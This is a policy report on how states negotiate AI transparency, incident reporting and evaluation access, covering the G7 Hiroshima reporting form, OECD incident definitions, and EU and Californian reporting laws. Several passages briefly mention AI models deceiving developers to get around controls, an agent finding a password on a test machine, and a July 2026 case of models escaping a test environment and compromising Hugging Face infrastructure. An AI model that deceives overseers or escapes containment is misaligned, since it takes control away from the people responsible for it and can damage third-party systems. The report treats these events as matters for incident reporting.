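# Negotiating AI transparency, incident reporting and evaluation access between states

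## What is negotiated, where and by whom

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI models, but the effects of those models cross borders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in an analysis of US-China talks that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developers work in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Since about 2023, governments have been negotiating what they should tell one another about these models. The talks cover what developers must disclose, who must report an accident, and who may test a model before its public release.

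States negotiate these issues in several forums. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the meetings held over roughly six weeks in 2026. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had lunch with AI executives at Évian in France. The United Nations held a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that was open to all 193 members. China hosted a conference in Shanghai, where it wants to base a World AI Cooperation Organization that 29 countries have signed an agreement to found. The United States and China also negotiate directly, and since September 2026 they have planned an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Only some of these forums admit companies. The former US official R. David Edelman explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that "intergovernmental" generally means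 companies and civil society are excluded. This is awkward for AI negotiations because private firms hold most of the information that governments want.

Three kinds of promise recur in these negotiations. A transparency commitment is a promise by a company or a state to disclose how it develops, tests or governs AI systems. Incident reporting means telling a designated body, or another state, about an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Evaluation access is permission for outsiders, usually government testers, to examine a model, often before its release.

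Governments have good reason to want transparency, incident reports and evaluation access from other countries. A government cannot send its own inspectors into a foreign laboratory uninvited, and goodwill is a poor substitute for inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that any agreement on AI development will benefit if governments can verify what foreign developers do. Early news of an incident abroad also gives a government more time to protect its own country's networks.

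Governments that ask others for this information tend to be less willing to provide it themselves. An incident report may show a rival what a model can do and how poorly its developer guarded it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that it can also give a company a reputation for building unsafe products. A state with a national champion to protect will share some of that concern. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds that reporting creates work for firms and for the authorities that have to read the reports. The United States has kept its own early-access scheme voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days with a model before release, and expressly states that it does not create a compulsory licence. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter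 on Chinese technology and policy, China may also see proposals for an AI deal as a covert way to contain its rise, and it hesitates to offer the openness that arms control in other fields depends on.

### Seven elements of a reporting commitment

Two governments can both favour incident reporting and mean quite different things by it. The differences show once somebody splits the commitment into its elements, of which there are seven: who reports, what triggers the report, to whom, how soon, with what content, under what confidentiality, and with what consequence. Suppose that two states agree on the following clause, which is invented and much simpler than a real one would be:

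> A company that has trained a frontier model shall inform its national AI safety institute within 72 hours of learning that the model has entered a computer system without permission. The company shall give the date, the name of the model, the kind of system affected and the steps taken so far. The institute shall pass the report, without the company's name, to the institute of the other state within a further 48 hours. Neither state shall publish the report or punish the company for the event. A company that fails to report shall pay a fine.

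(A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and an AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models.) Taken apart, the clause looks like this:

| Element | In the invented clause |
|---|---|
| Who reports | The company that trained the model, then its national institute |
| Trigger | The model enters a computer system without permission, with or without damage |
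| To whom | The national institute, then the other state's institute |
| How soon | 72 hours, then 48 hours more |
| Content | Date, model, kind of system affected, steps taken |
| Confidentiality | No publication; the other state does not learn the company's name |
| Consequence | No punishment for the event; a fine for silence |

The trigger contains the notification threshold, which is how serious an event must be before anyone has to report it. The invented clause sets it very low, since any unauthorised entry counts. Legislators have chosen different thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues read it, requires companies to report harm that has already happened, but not near misses. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also covers some events that come before any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe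 materially more likely. European companies have between two and 15 days to report, depending on the harm. Californian companies have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Experience in older industries suggests that confidentiality and consequence conflict. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals. It classifies such systems along seven dimensions, which overlap with the elements above but include no deadline. The first is the system's purpose, which can be to learn from accidents or to hold somebody to account for them. Few systems manage both, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. American aviation grants limited immunity from enforcement to encourage voluntary reports (*The California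 Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). The invented clause takes a similar approach by punishing only the failure to report. It would probably come under political pressure the first time an incident killed somebody, when a promise not to punish the company would be hard to defend in any parliament.

A government can report only the incidents it knows about, so an international promise to report them depends on domestic reporting rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says Washington and Beijing would each need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on a threshold for telling each other. By Wei and Heim's count, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with such rules for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California has legislated since, but companies covered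 by its law normally report to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than to federal officials who could alert Beijing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements on who would staff the planned US–China channel or what would follow an alert, so at least one of the seven elements, the consequence, was still unspecified.

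### Instruments and what they bind

The same clause could go into several kinds of document, and its force would depend on which one. A treaty binds the states that ratify it and reaches companies only through the laws those states then pass. The force of a treaty clause also depends on its verb. According to the *Guide for Negotiators of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2021), a handbook for newcomers to environmental diplomacy, "shall" almost always creates a duty, "should" only advises and "may" creates no obligation. "Shall endeavour to report" obliges a state to try. A phrase such as "as appropriate" lets the state judge whether it needs to do anything.

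A declaration creates no legal rights or duties, but it records what a group of states was willing to sign. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, began with a non-binding declaration in December 2025 and had 24 signatories by the following summer. Declarations sometimes lead to treaties. According to the United Nations' *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985), a report by the Secretary-General on how treaties are made, the General Assembly often adopts a declaration first, to improve matters quickly or to try out principles before fixing them in a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights followed this path. The Declaration on the Rights of the Child was adopted in 1959, and states were still working on the corresponding treaty two decades later, when the Secretary-General reported. Negotiators can also deliberately leave the choice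 of instrument open. They adopted a UN set of rules on restrictive business practices as principles, on the understanding that a treaty might replace them.

No foreign state is a party to a company's pledge, so none can complain of a breach under international law. The pledge binds the company mostly through its reputation. Canadian firms, for instance, have volunteered to keep information about incidents, as Wei and Heim record. A reporting form is formally weaker still, because nobody is obliged to answer its questions, but it can standardize what firms report so that their answers are comparable. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced such a form for AI developers. Officials updated it in May 2026, but the leaders' texts at Évian a month later did not mention the process.

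AI safety institutes also make agreements with each other. The American and British institutes signed the first in April 2024, promising to share data for evaluations and to conduct joint red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes later agreements that Singapore and Canada made with Britain on the same model. Two agencies can sign such an agreement under their existing powers and budgets, without asking a parliament. For the same reason, a new minister can let it lapse. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also made testing agreements directly with companies, first with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and then with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

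### From mandate to follow-up

A negotiation starts when somebody with authority, such as the General Assembly or a pair of presidents, gives officials a mandate to negotiate. The later stages are an agenda, a draft, adoption and follow-up. Talks can stall at any stage, meaning that they continue or lapse without producing any further obligation. The UN produced some 200 treaties in under 35 years, by such varied routes that the Secretary-General's review makes only one generalisation, that the work nearly always passes through several bodies, from a small group at the start to one that represents all the likely parties at the end. The time needed varies enormously. The International Labour Organization has a fixed process of up to 30 months, with a questionnaire to governments and two readings at its conferences, while UN human rights texts have taken from a little over a year to decades.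 Even 30 months looks long for AI, because the UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double at least four times before a vote at the end of the 30 months.

Talks may have only a limited mandate. The UN's AI dialogue, for example, so far has authority for only one more session. States may also agree to talk without settling an agenda. When Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI, the Chinese announcement gave no details of scope, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, noted that the format of participation was also unclear. Leaving such questions unsettled can harm the talks. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who has worked on China policy in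 government, calls the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, "shambolic". He blames the preparation, because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and about what they would achieve.

Negotiators put square brackets around any words in a draft that they haven't agreed on. Had the two states in the invented example disagreed about the deadline, their draft might have read "within [24 hours] [15 days]". Brackets can sit inside brackets. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN conferences, describes delegates in a negotiation on women and armed conflict who removed the outer brackets from a paragraph on gender balance in international courts but kept the inner ones around a mention of foreign occupation. They had agreed to include the paragraph but still disagreed about its contents. When the parties cannot resolve the bracketed text,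 the chair may issue a statement intended to capture the majority view, but they are free to ignore the statement. They may also decide to organise a workshop, which the negotiators' guide describes as a common fallback when nobody can agree on action and usually a way to delay.

States adopt texts by vote or by consensus. In the committees of the General Assembly, each member has one vote and a majority of those present and voting decides, according to a United Nations note on the rules of procedure. Under consensus, a text passes if nobody explicitly objects, so any participant can hold up the rest. The Secretary-General's review suggests that consensus may be partly responsible for the open-ended length of the UN's negotiations on outer space, but it also finds that states seem to accept the resulting treaties faster. Acceptance matters for AI because the UN's scientific panel estimates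 that the United States holds roughly 75% and China 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. A majority could outvote either country, but without their acceptance the rules would cover very few frontier models.

Follow-up consists of ratification, the first reports and the next meeting. It is the easiest stage to neglect, especially when governments change. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue with China but found little interest. Sullivan is not a neutral source on his successors, but official talks did not resume before 2026.

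### The people who negotiate

Political negotiators are diplomats, ministers and their staff, who can commit a government and trade one issue against another. Technical negotiators are the scientists, evaluators, standards staff and secretariats who settle definitions, methods and forms, usually without the power to commit anyone. In UN practice, experts tend to start the work and government representatives take over later, though on politically sensitive subjects the work may go back and forth between large meetings and small groups. Talks run into trouble when one side sends political negotiators and the other sends technical ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this happened in Geneva in 2024, when the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Presumably neither team could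 say much about the subject the other had come to discuss.

Delegation size also affects how much of a negotiation a state can follow. At one UN climate conference, the EU and an allied group of rich countries had six times as many delegates per country as the developing countries' bloc, according to the negotiators' guide. A delegation of one or two people cannot follow several working groups at once, so the guide advises it to pick one or two issues and share notes with its allies.

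Some of the most candid conversations take place without negotiators. Diplomats call official meetings between governments Track One, and unofficial meetings of experts and former officials from different countries Track Two. Think tanks or universities usually host the latter. In May 2024, while the official delegations met in Geneva, American and Chinese experts held a Track Two meeting on AI in Thailand. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Vincent (2024), in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, that its purpose was frank discussion that governments might not be able to have officially. According to China-US Focus, participants in these exchanges have clarified terms, gone through case studies and simulated crises. Edelman stresses that Track Two offers deniability, because a government can adopt or reject an idea from it without having to explain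 why.

It is harder to establish whether Track Two meetings change what governments do. The best testimony is in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report from September 2026. Sarah Beran was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council when direct talks between the US and Chinese militaries broke off in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. She says her side used Track Two meetings to float ideas about how those talks might resume, at what level and on which topics, and then took the ideas back into formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military dialogue in 2023. In 2024 the two leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan makes the larger claim that this agreement was possible only because of years of quiet Track Two work on the topic.

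Beran's account carries more weight because she describes steps she helped to take, while Shanahan infers a cause from a sequence of events. Both have a stake in the method (Beran is about to lead an organisation that runs such dialogues), and her example concerns military communications, not AI. The government in her example also wanted an agreement and was looking for a quiet way to get one. Track Two can do less when a government does not want an agreement. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a dialogue run by another Washington think tank, told NPR that such meetings can gain time and prepare the ground but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Some participants find the Trump administration less engaged than its predecessors.

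### Chips and export controls

US export controls on advanced AI chips come up in almost every conversation between Washington and Beijing about AI. Export controls are national rules that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain buyers or require a licence for it. Developers train and run frontier models on large numbers of these chips in data centres, and the computing power the chips supply is called compute. Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back and accuses Washington of following a "Cold War playbook". It is also suspicious of proposals that have nothing to do with chips. Sullivan says the Chinese naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". A country that already has trouble buying compute may well fear that whatever it discloses about its models will help the other side tighten the controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements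 About AI Development* offers no reassurance, since it mentions strong chip controls, together with very strong security around American models, as a possible reason why international cooperation might not be needed. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side quickly turned to export controls. When Bessent proposed an AI incident alert to Chinese officials in September 2026, export controls were not up for discussion, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

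## The G7 Hiroshima Process and its company reporting form

Because China is not in the G7, the group could take up AI transparency without first settling the dispute over chips. It began with a code of conduct for AI developers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with its own technical staff, then turned the code into a questionnaire. Companies answer it voluntarily, and their answers are public.

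### From code to questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. That December their digital ministers adopted a package of texts, and the leaders endorsed it. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes the package's main parts. A set of guiding principles applies to everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The International Code of Conduct, which is voluntary, lists 11 actions for developers, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and authenticating content. The ministers still had to decide how anyone would find out whether a company was following the code.

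They took that up under Italy's presidency. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024 they promised to develop a way of monitoring the code, and their working group of officials asked the OECD to design one. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a G7 summary of this stage, the OECD was to monitor only the "voluntary application and implementation" of the code by organisations that had chosen to implement it. The leaders reaffirmed the plan at their summit in Apulia and left the questions to the working group, the OECD and experts from companies, universities and civil society.

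The OECD piloted its draft from 9 July to 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries, including AI developers, start-ups, research institutions, and AI compliance and auditing firms. It presented the results to the G7 on 18 September. The summary doesn't include the participants' complaints, but the planned changes suggest what they were. The OECD was to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes so that companies would not have to duplicate work, shorten the text where possible, build a website that was easier to use, and propose a brand that participating companies could use.

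The form opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, a little under 11 months after Trento. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had committed to report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gives 15 April as the deadline. All 13 submitted reports. The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, though Bogen and colleagues date their publication to the beginning of May.

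### Seven sections and 39 questions

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections of very unequal length.

| Section | Questions | One thing the company has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How it classifies AI risks, such as "unreasonable risks" |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | When it tests in secure environments, if at all |
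| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | Whether it gives information about the sources of its training data |
| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | Whether it reports information about incidents publicly |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | How users can tell that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Research and investment in AI safety and societal risks | 4 | What it does to minimise social and environmental risks |
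| Human and global interests | 4 | Which digital literacy schemes it supports |

Nearly all answers are free text of any length. One of the few yes-or-no questions is whether the company uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. The OECD estimates in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that the form takes three to four hours to complete, and it tells companies to leave out anything confidential.

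Under the rules in the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company must attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, answer every question and report again within 12 months. Before publishing the report in full, the OECD secretariat checks that the company is based in an eligible country, that no question is blank and that the links work. It does not check whether the answers are true. A listing under the framework's brand is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. The OECD can remove a company from the list, for example if its actions prove inconsistent with its own report. A journalist, a rival or a former employee would presumably have to discover the inconsistency, since nobody at the OECD examines the substance of the reports.

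The form's trigger, one of the seven elements of a reporting commitment, is unusual because companies report annually and no event obliges them to report sooner. The OECD may, however, request a supplement between annual reports. The form's questions about incidents cover only procedures, such as whether the company documents its response and whom it tells. A company could complete the form truthfully a week after a serious incident without mentioning it. The framework therefore contains a transparency commitment but no incident reporting, for which the OECD has a separate format.

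The published answers vary a good deal in how much they disclose. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains how the company classifies risks. It tracks several categories of risk, scores each model's capability and the risk that remains after safeguards, and requires certain safeguards once a model's capability reaches "High". A reader could later ask OpenAI whether a particular model had reached that level. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question only by referring the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub. More than 30 of Anthropic's 39 answers are pointers of this kind. A few are specific, such as the statement that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year after that.

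The pages Anthropic links to in its form may be detailed, so the links don't show that it discloses less than its competitors. But Anthropic can rewrite those pages at any time, and readers have to leave the form to compare companies.

A report's length doesn't indicate its substance either. TELUS Digital's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is 43 pages long, longer than any other except Microsoft's. It scores the risk of change requests by urgency, impact, complexity and confidence, none of which is specific to AI. An average of 2.5 or less is low risk and 3.5 or more is high, which makes this one of the more precise answers in the collection. Elsewhere the company writes that it "appears to have a comprehensive approach" to risks across the life of a system, which is odd wording for a self-description. It also marked several sections as not applicable because, as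 Bogen and colleagues note, it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

### Who reported, and what the Brookings study recommends

Bogen and colleagues published the fullest outside assessment of the first round in January 2026. They read all 24 reports that companies had submitted by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers, civil society representatives, and practitioners from major developers and deployers. Earlier studies by the OECD and by researchers at the University of Tokyo had relied on organisations that took part. The new study also sought out people who had never heard of the form and organisations that knew of it but had not reported. The survey is the weakest part of the evidence because it recruited its 110 respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and it is unclear how well they represent the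 field. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

Japanese organisations wrote nine of the 24 reports, American ones seven, and Canadian and German ones two each. The other four came from South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark. The South Korean report, which ran to 14 pages, came from a preparatory school. Bogen and colleagues list every organisation in their annex. No company from France, Italy or the United Kingdom had reported, although all three governments helped commission the form and Italy held the G7 presidency while the OECD drafted it. The AI developers Meta, xAI and Mistral had not reported either, nor had any Chinese company.

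Some of the organisations that did not report knew about the form. Seventeen organisations sat on the task force that advised on it, and fewer than half of them completed it. Other companies were not allowed to report. The framework has a Friends Group of 57 countries and one region that support its principles, but it accepts reports only from companies in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that have adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Thirteen members of the Friends Group, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, met none of these conditions when the study appeared.

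The study's main finding is that letting organisations answer in any way brought in very different participants and made their reports hard to compare. Thirteen wrote about the company as a whole, ten mixed company policy with material on particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. This was partly because of how the questions were worded, since a company asked "Does your organization do X?" can answer yes without elaborating. Bogen and colleagues also found that some companies under the heaviest public scrutiny gave less detail than others, although they had the staff to give more, and directed readers to documents they controlled. Companies did benefit internally, because filling in the form can show them who is responsible for what and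 where they have no policy.

To make reports easier to compare, the study recommends that the OECD combine open questions with structured ones, say which questions are for developers and which for deployers, add some quantitative measures, publish examples of good answers and let readers filter reports by type and size of company. It also recommends that each report state whether anyone independent has checked any part of it and, if so, who did, when and with what result, which is a milder step than requiring an audit. To give companies a reason to take part, it says governments in the Friends Group and large corporate customers should consider counting a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts, funding or partnerships.

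These aims conflict. A company with weak practices has little to gain from a form that reveals them, and Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that companies may resist comparison for that reason. When the Tokyo researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports, the participants they consulted objected. A contract is probably the only incentive on the list strong enough to overcome this resistance, because the prospect of good publicity does least to motivate companies that would compare poorly.

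The study has ties to the companies it assesses. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, give unrestricted money to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time of publication. The study's criticism of large developers suggests that these ties didn't soften its findings much. The ties may be relevant to what the study leaves out, since none of its recommendations would require a company to report.

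### Version 2.0

The OECD launched the second version on 28 May 2026 in Paris, on the margins of a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Organisations from seven countries had tried it out. Companies also helped to write it. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft contributed through an informal task force led by the OECD. The new version's stated purpose was to bring in smaller firms and companies that use AI without developing it.

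The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven sections and reduces the 39 questions to 31. The OECD calls the new form "streamlined", but that depends on whether one counts its more than 40 lettered follow-ups. Respondents first state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy them, and symbols beside each question show who it is meant for. Tick-boxes replace much of the free text. On testing, for example, a company can tick internal red-teaming, independent red-teaming, public benchmarks and over a dozen other practices.

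Several of the additions reflect changes in AI since 2024. Companies that develop or deploy AI agents, systems that plan and act with some autonomy, now state how they constrain and monitor them. A new question covers the threshold at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable, and its note refers to the pledges companies made at Seoul. Another new question, answered yes or no, is whether any national AI safety institute took part in testing. This brings evaluation access into the framework for the first time, but only as a fact to disclose, so a company can answer no without breaking any rule.

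Version 2.0 partly addresses the study's points on comparability. Anyone can now count how many model developers use independent red-teamers, which would have meant reading hundreds of pages of the first reports. But a tick gives little information, since a company can tick "internal red teaming" after one afternoon's work. The open follow-up questions will reveal this only if the company answers them candidly. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, lighter form for organisations with less capacity, so that the OECD would not need to lower expectations for everyone else. The OECD instead made one form for all organisations, and it did not add a question on whether anyone had audited the answers.

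More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version by the time of the launch, about twice as many as had completed the old one. The OECD (2026) list includes Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. It does not include Anthropic and Google, which both reported in 2025, or Meta and xAI, although any of them could still report without a pledge. Many of the organisations listed are French, including Capgemini, Criteo and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. No French company had reported in the first round, and France held the G7 presidency at the time of the launch, so encouragement from a company's own government may affect participation more than the design of the questions does. The OECD asked companies that wanted to be included in its next review to report by 1 September 2026.

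### The silence at Évian

G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after the launch, and adopted nine declarations. According to Tanner and colleagues, the AI commitments dealt largely with protecting children, such as through chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age and joint measures against AI-generated abuse material, and the leaders also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. Three of the authors had also worked on the January study, so they were presumably looking for a mention of it.

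The omission may mean little, since leaders' texts leave out many programmes that continue, and the OECD went on collecting reports. Still, the leaders had mentioned the reporting framework in Apulia two years earlier, when it was only a draft. They also had an occasion to mention it at Évian, where executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral joined them for lunch. Four of those companies had reported in 2025, one had just pledged to, and Meta had done neither. The leaders could easily have added a sentence urging all six to report.

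### Why the G7 finished its text

The work may have moved quickly because technical negotiators did the drafting. The OECD's staff and the outside experts could test a disputed question on 20 organisations and rewrite it, whereas ministers would have had to bargain over it. The work was also well protected from politics, since companies don't need a minister's permission to fill in the form. The form opened less than three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House, and the OECD was able to revise it the following year.

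The other explanation is that the text contained nothing for governments to fight over. No state has to make its companies report, read their reports or respond to them, and no state discloses anything about its own use of AI. Industry also had little reason to object, and Business at OECD, which represents companies there, called the framework "a promising potential tool". The same working group would have found it much harder to agree on the hypothetical clause in the previous section, which included a 72-hour deadline, a fine and a duty to inform a foreign government.

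The order of events favours this second explanation. The G7 made the code voluntary in 2023 and wrote "voluntary" into the OECD's mandate in 2024, before anyone had drafted a question for the reporting form, so the technical staff had no duty to remove from the text. Their quick work shows that experts can finish a task once governments have removed the contentious part. It is much weaker evidence that experts could settle a binding rule, which the G7 has not asked them to attempt. The G7 was also an easy group to work in, because its seven members are allies and China is not one of them.

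Delegation probably did help with the remaining work, since ministers seem unlikely to have agreed on 39 questions or returned a year later to sort them by type of company. But the OECD can change only the form. It cannot give reporting companies an advantage in public procurement or make Meta answer. Governments make those decisions, and a procurement preference would at least show whether any of them values the reports enough to use them.

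## Agreeing on what an AI incident is and when to report it

The OECD had to define an AI incident before it could design its format for incident reports, which is separate from the G7's form. Governments that negotiate a reporting duty also have to define an incident.

### Actual and potential harm

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) resulted from more than 18 months of discussion between an expert group on AI incidents and the OECD's working party of government policymakers. They drew on an earlier review of how other industries use such terms, according to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

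The definitions distinguish actual from potential harm. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves graver harm, such as a death. An AI disaster disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and a serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

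Under these definitions, a near miss, in which nobody was harmed but somebody easily could have been, is a hazard. The word "plausibly" is hard to apply. Air traffic controllers can measure how close two aircraft came, but nobody has a comparable measure for an AI agent that finds a password on a test machine and doesn't use it. One official might want every such event reported and another might want none reported, and both could defend their reading of the definition.

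The Future Society, a think tank, took up this problem at its Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025. Its closed session on incidents brought together 36 people from governments, AI companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society in 12 countries. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of the session, describes a "moving boundary", where a narrow definition leaves out near misses and early warnings, while a broad one produces too much noise. Participants also disagreed about whether to count deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as fraud with deepfakes, and harm that has no single cause, such as rapid job losses from automation. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes near misses and even unverified allegations because its editors want to catch weak signals. Legislators who plan to fine companies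 for failing to report incidents can hardly use such a broad definition.

Events during internal testing are difficult for another reason. The OECD's definition includes the development of AI systems, so a laboratory accident can be an incident, but developers also provoke bad behaviour deliberately to test their models. If a model breaks into a simulated network because its testers told it to try, the test has worked and nobody has been harmed. The same behaviour is an accident when the model reaches a real network. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An escape attempt that the developer blocks falls between these two cases. The Future Society points out that dangerous behaviour often appears first in internal use, where companies have no duty to document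 it for outsiders, so regulators are especially unlikely to hear about some of the most informative near misses.

### The common reporting framework

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, published in February 2025, lists 29 criteria for describing an incident. The criteria are meant to help policymakers understand incidents in different settings, identify high-risk systems and assess the effects on people and the planet. Of the seven elements of a reporting commitment, the framework mostly standardises the content. Countries that adopt it still use their own laws to set the deadline, the recipient and any penalty, and to decide how to respond to an incident. Two governments could therefore describe the same accident in comparable terms even if one fined the company and the other did nothing.

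This makes the framework easy to accept, for much the same reason as the G7 form. It also means the framework produces no reports unless somebody else requires or volunteers them. National legislation may give it more force. The European Commission says it seeks to align its approach to incident reporting with the OECD framework, and if other legislators do the same, reports written for different authorities will at least be comparable. The Future Society recommends this route, with reporting systems that can exchange information without having identical rules.

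### Laws with deadlines

European Union law imposes two reporting duties. The first, Article 73 of the AI Act, covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires reports to national market surveillance authorities within 15 days in general, ten days after a death and two days in the most severe cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so this duty has little practical effect yet.

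Article 55 matters more for frontier models. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies how many days providers have. The table below lists the code's reporting rules, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, beside those of California's SB 53.

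| Element | EU: Article 55 and the code | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Developer of a frontier model |
| Trigger | Serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, property or infrastructure | Critical safety incident, such as a death after loss of control of a model |
| To whom | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | State Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable public safety authority |
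| How soon | 2 to 15 days by severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Content | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, root cause, corrective action | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use |
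| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records requests |
| Consequence | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fine of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. China's rules on generative AI require providers to report unlawful content and misuse by users, and its rules on synthetic media require "timely" reports. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Chinese duties concern information and have no direct link to catastrophic risks from frontier models.

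All these deadlines depend on what the company knows. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that under Article 73 the clock starts once a provider is aware of a possible serious incident and has established that its system caused or probably caused it. The provider can then send an incomplete report and finish it later. Starting the clock at that point is sensible because companies can't report incidents they don't know about, but it gives them little reason to search their logs for old ones. To compensate, the code of practice requires signatories to follow media reports, research and incident databases, and to give users and outsiders a way to report problems.

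The trigger for reporting is the weaker part of the European rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning as the first purpose of reporting, but the duty to report arises only after harm. A report can still warn users of similar systems, but it comes too late for the first victim. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, adds that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticised.

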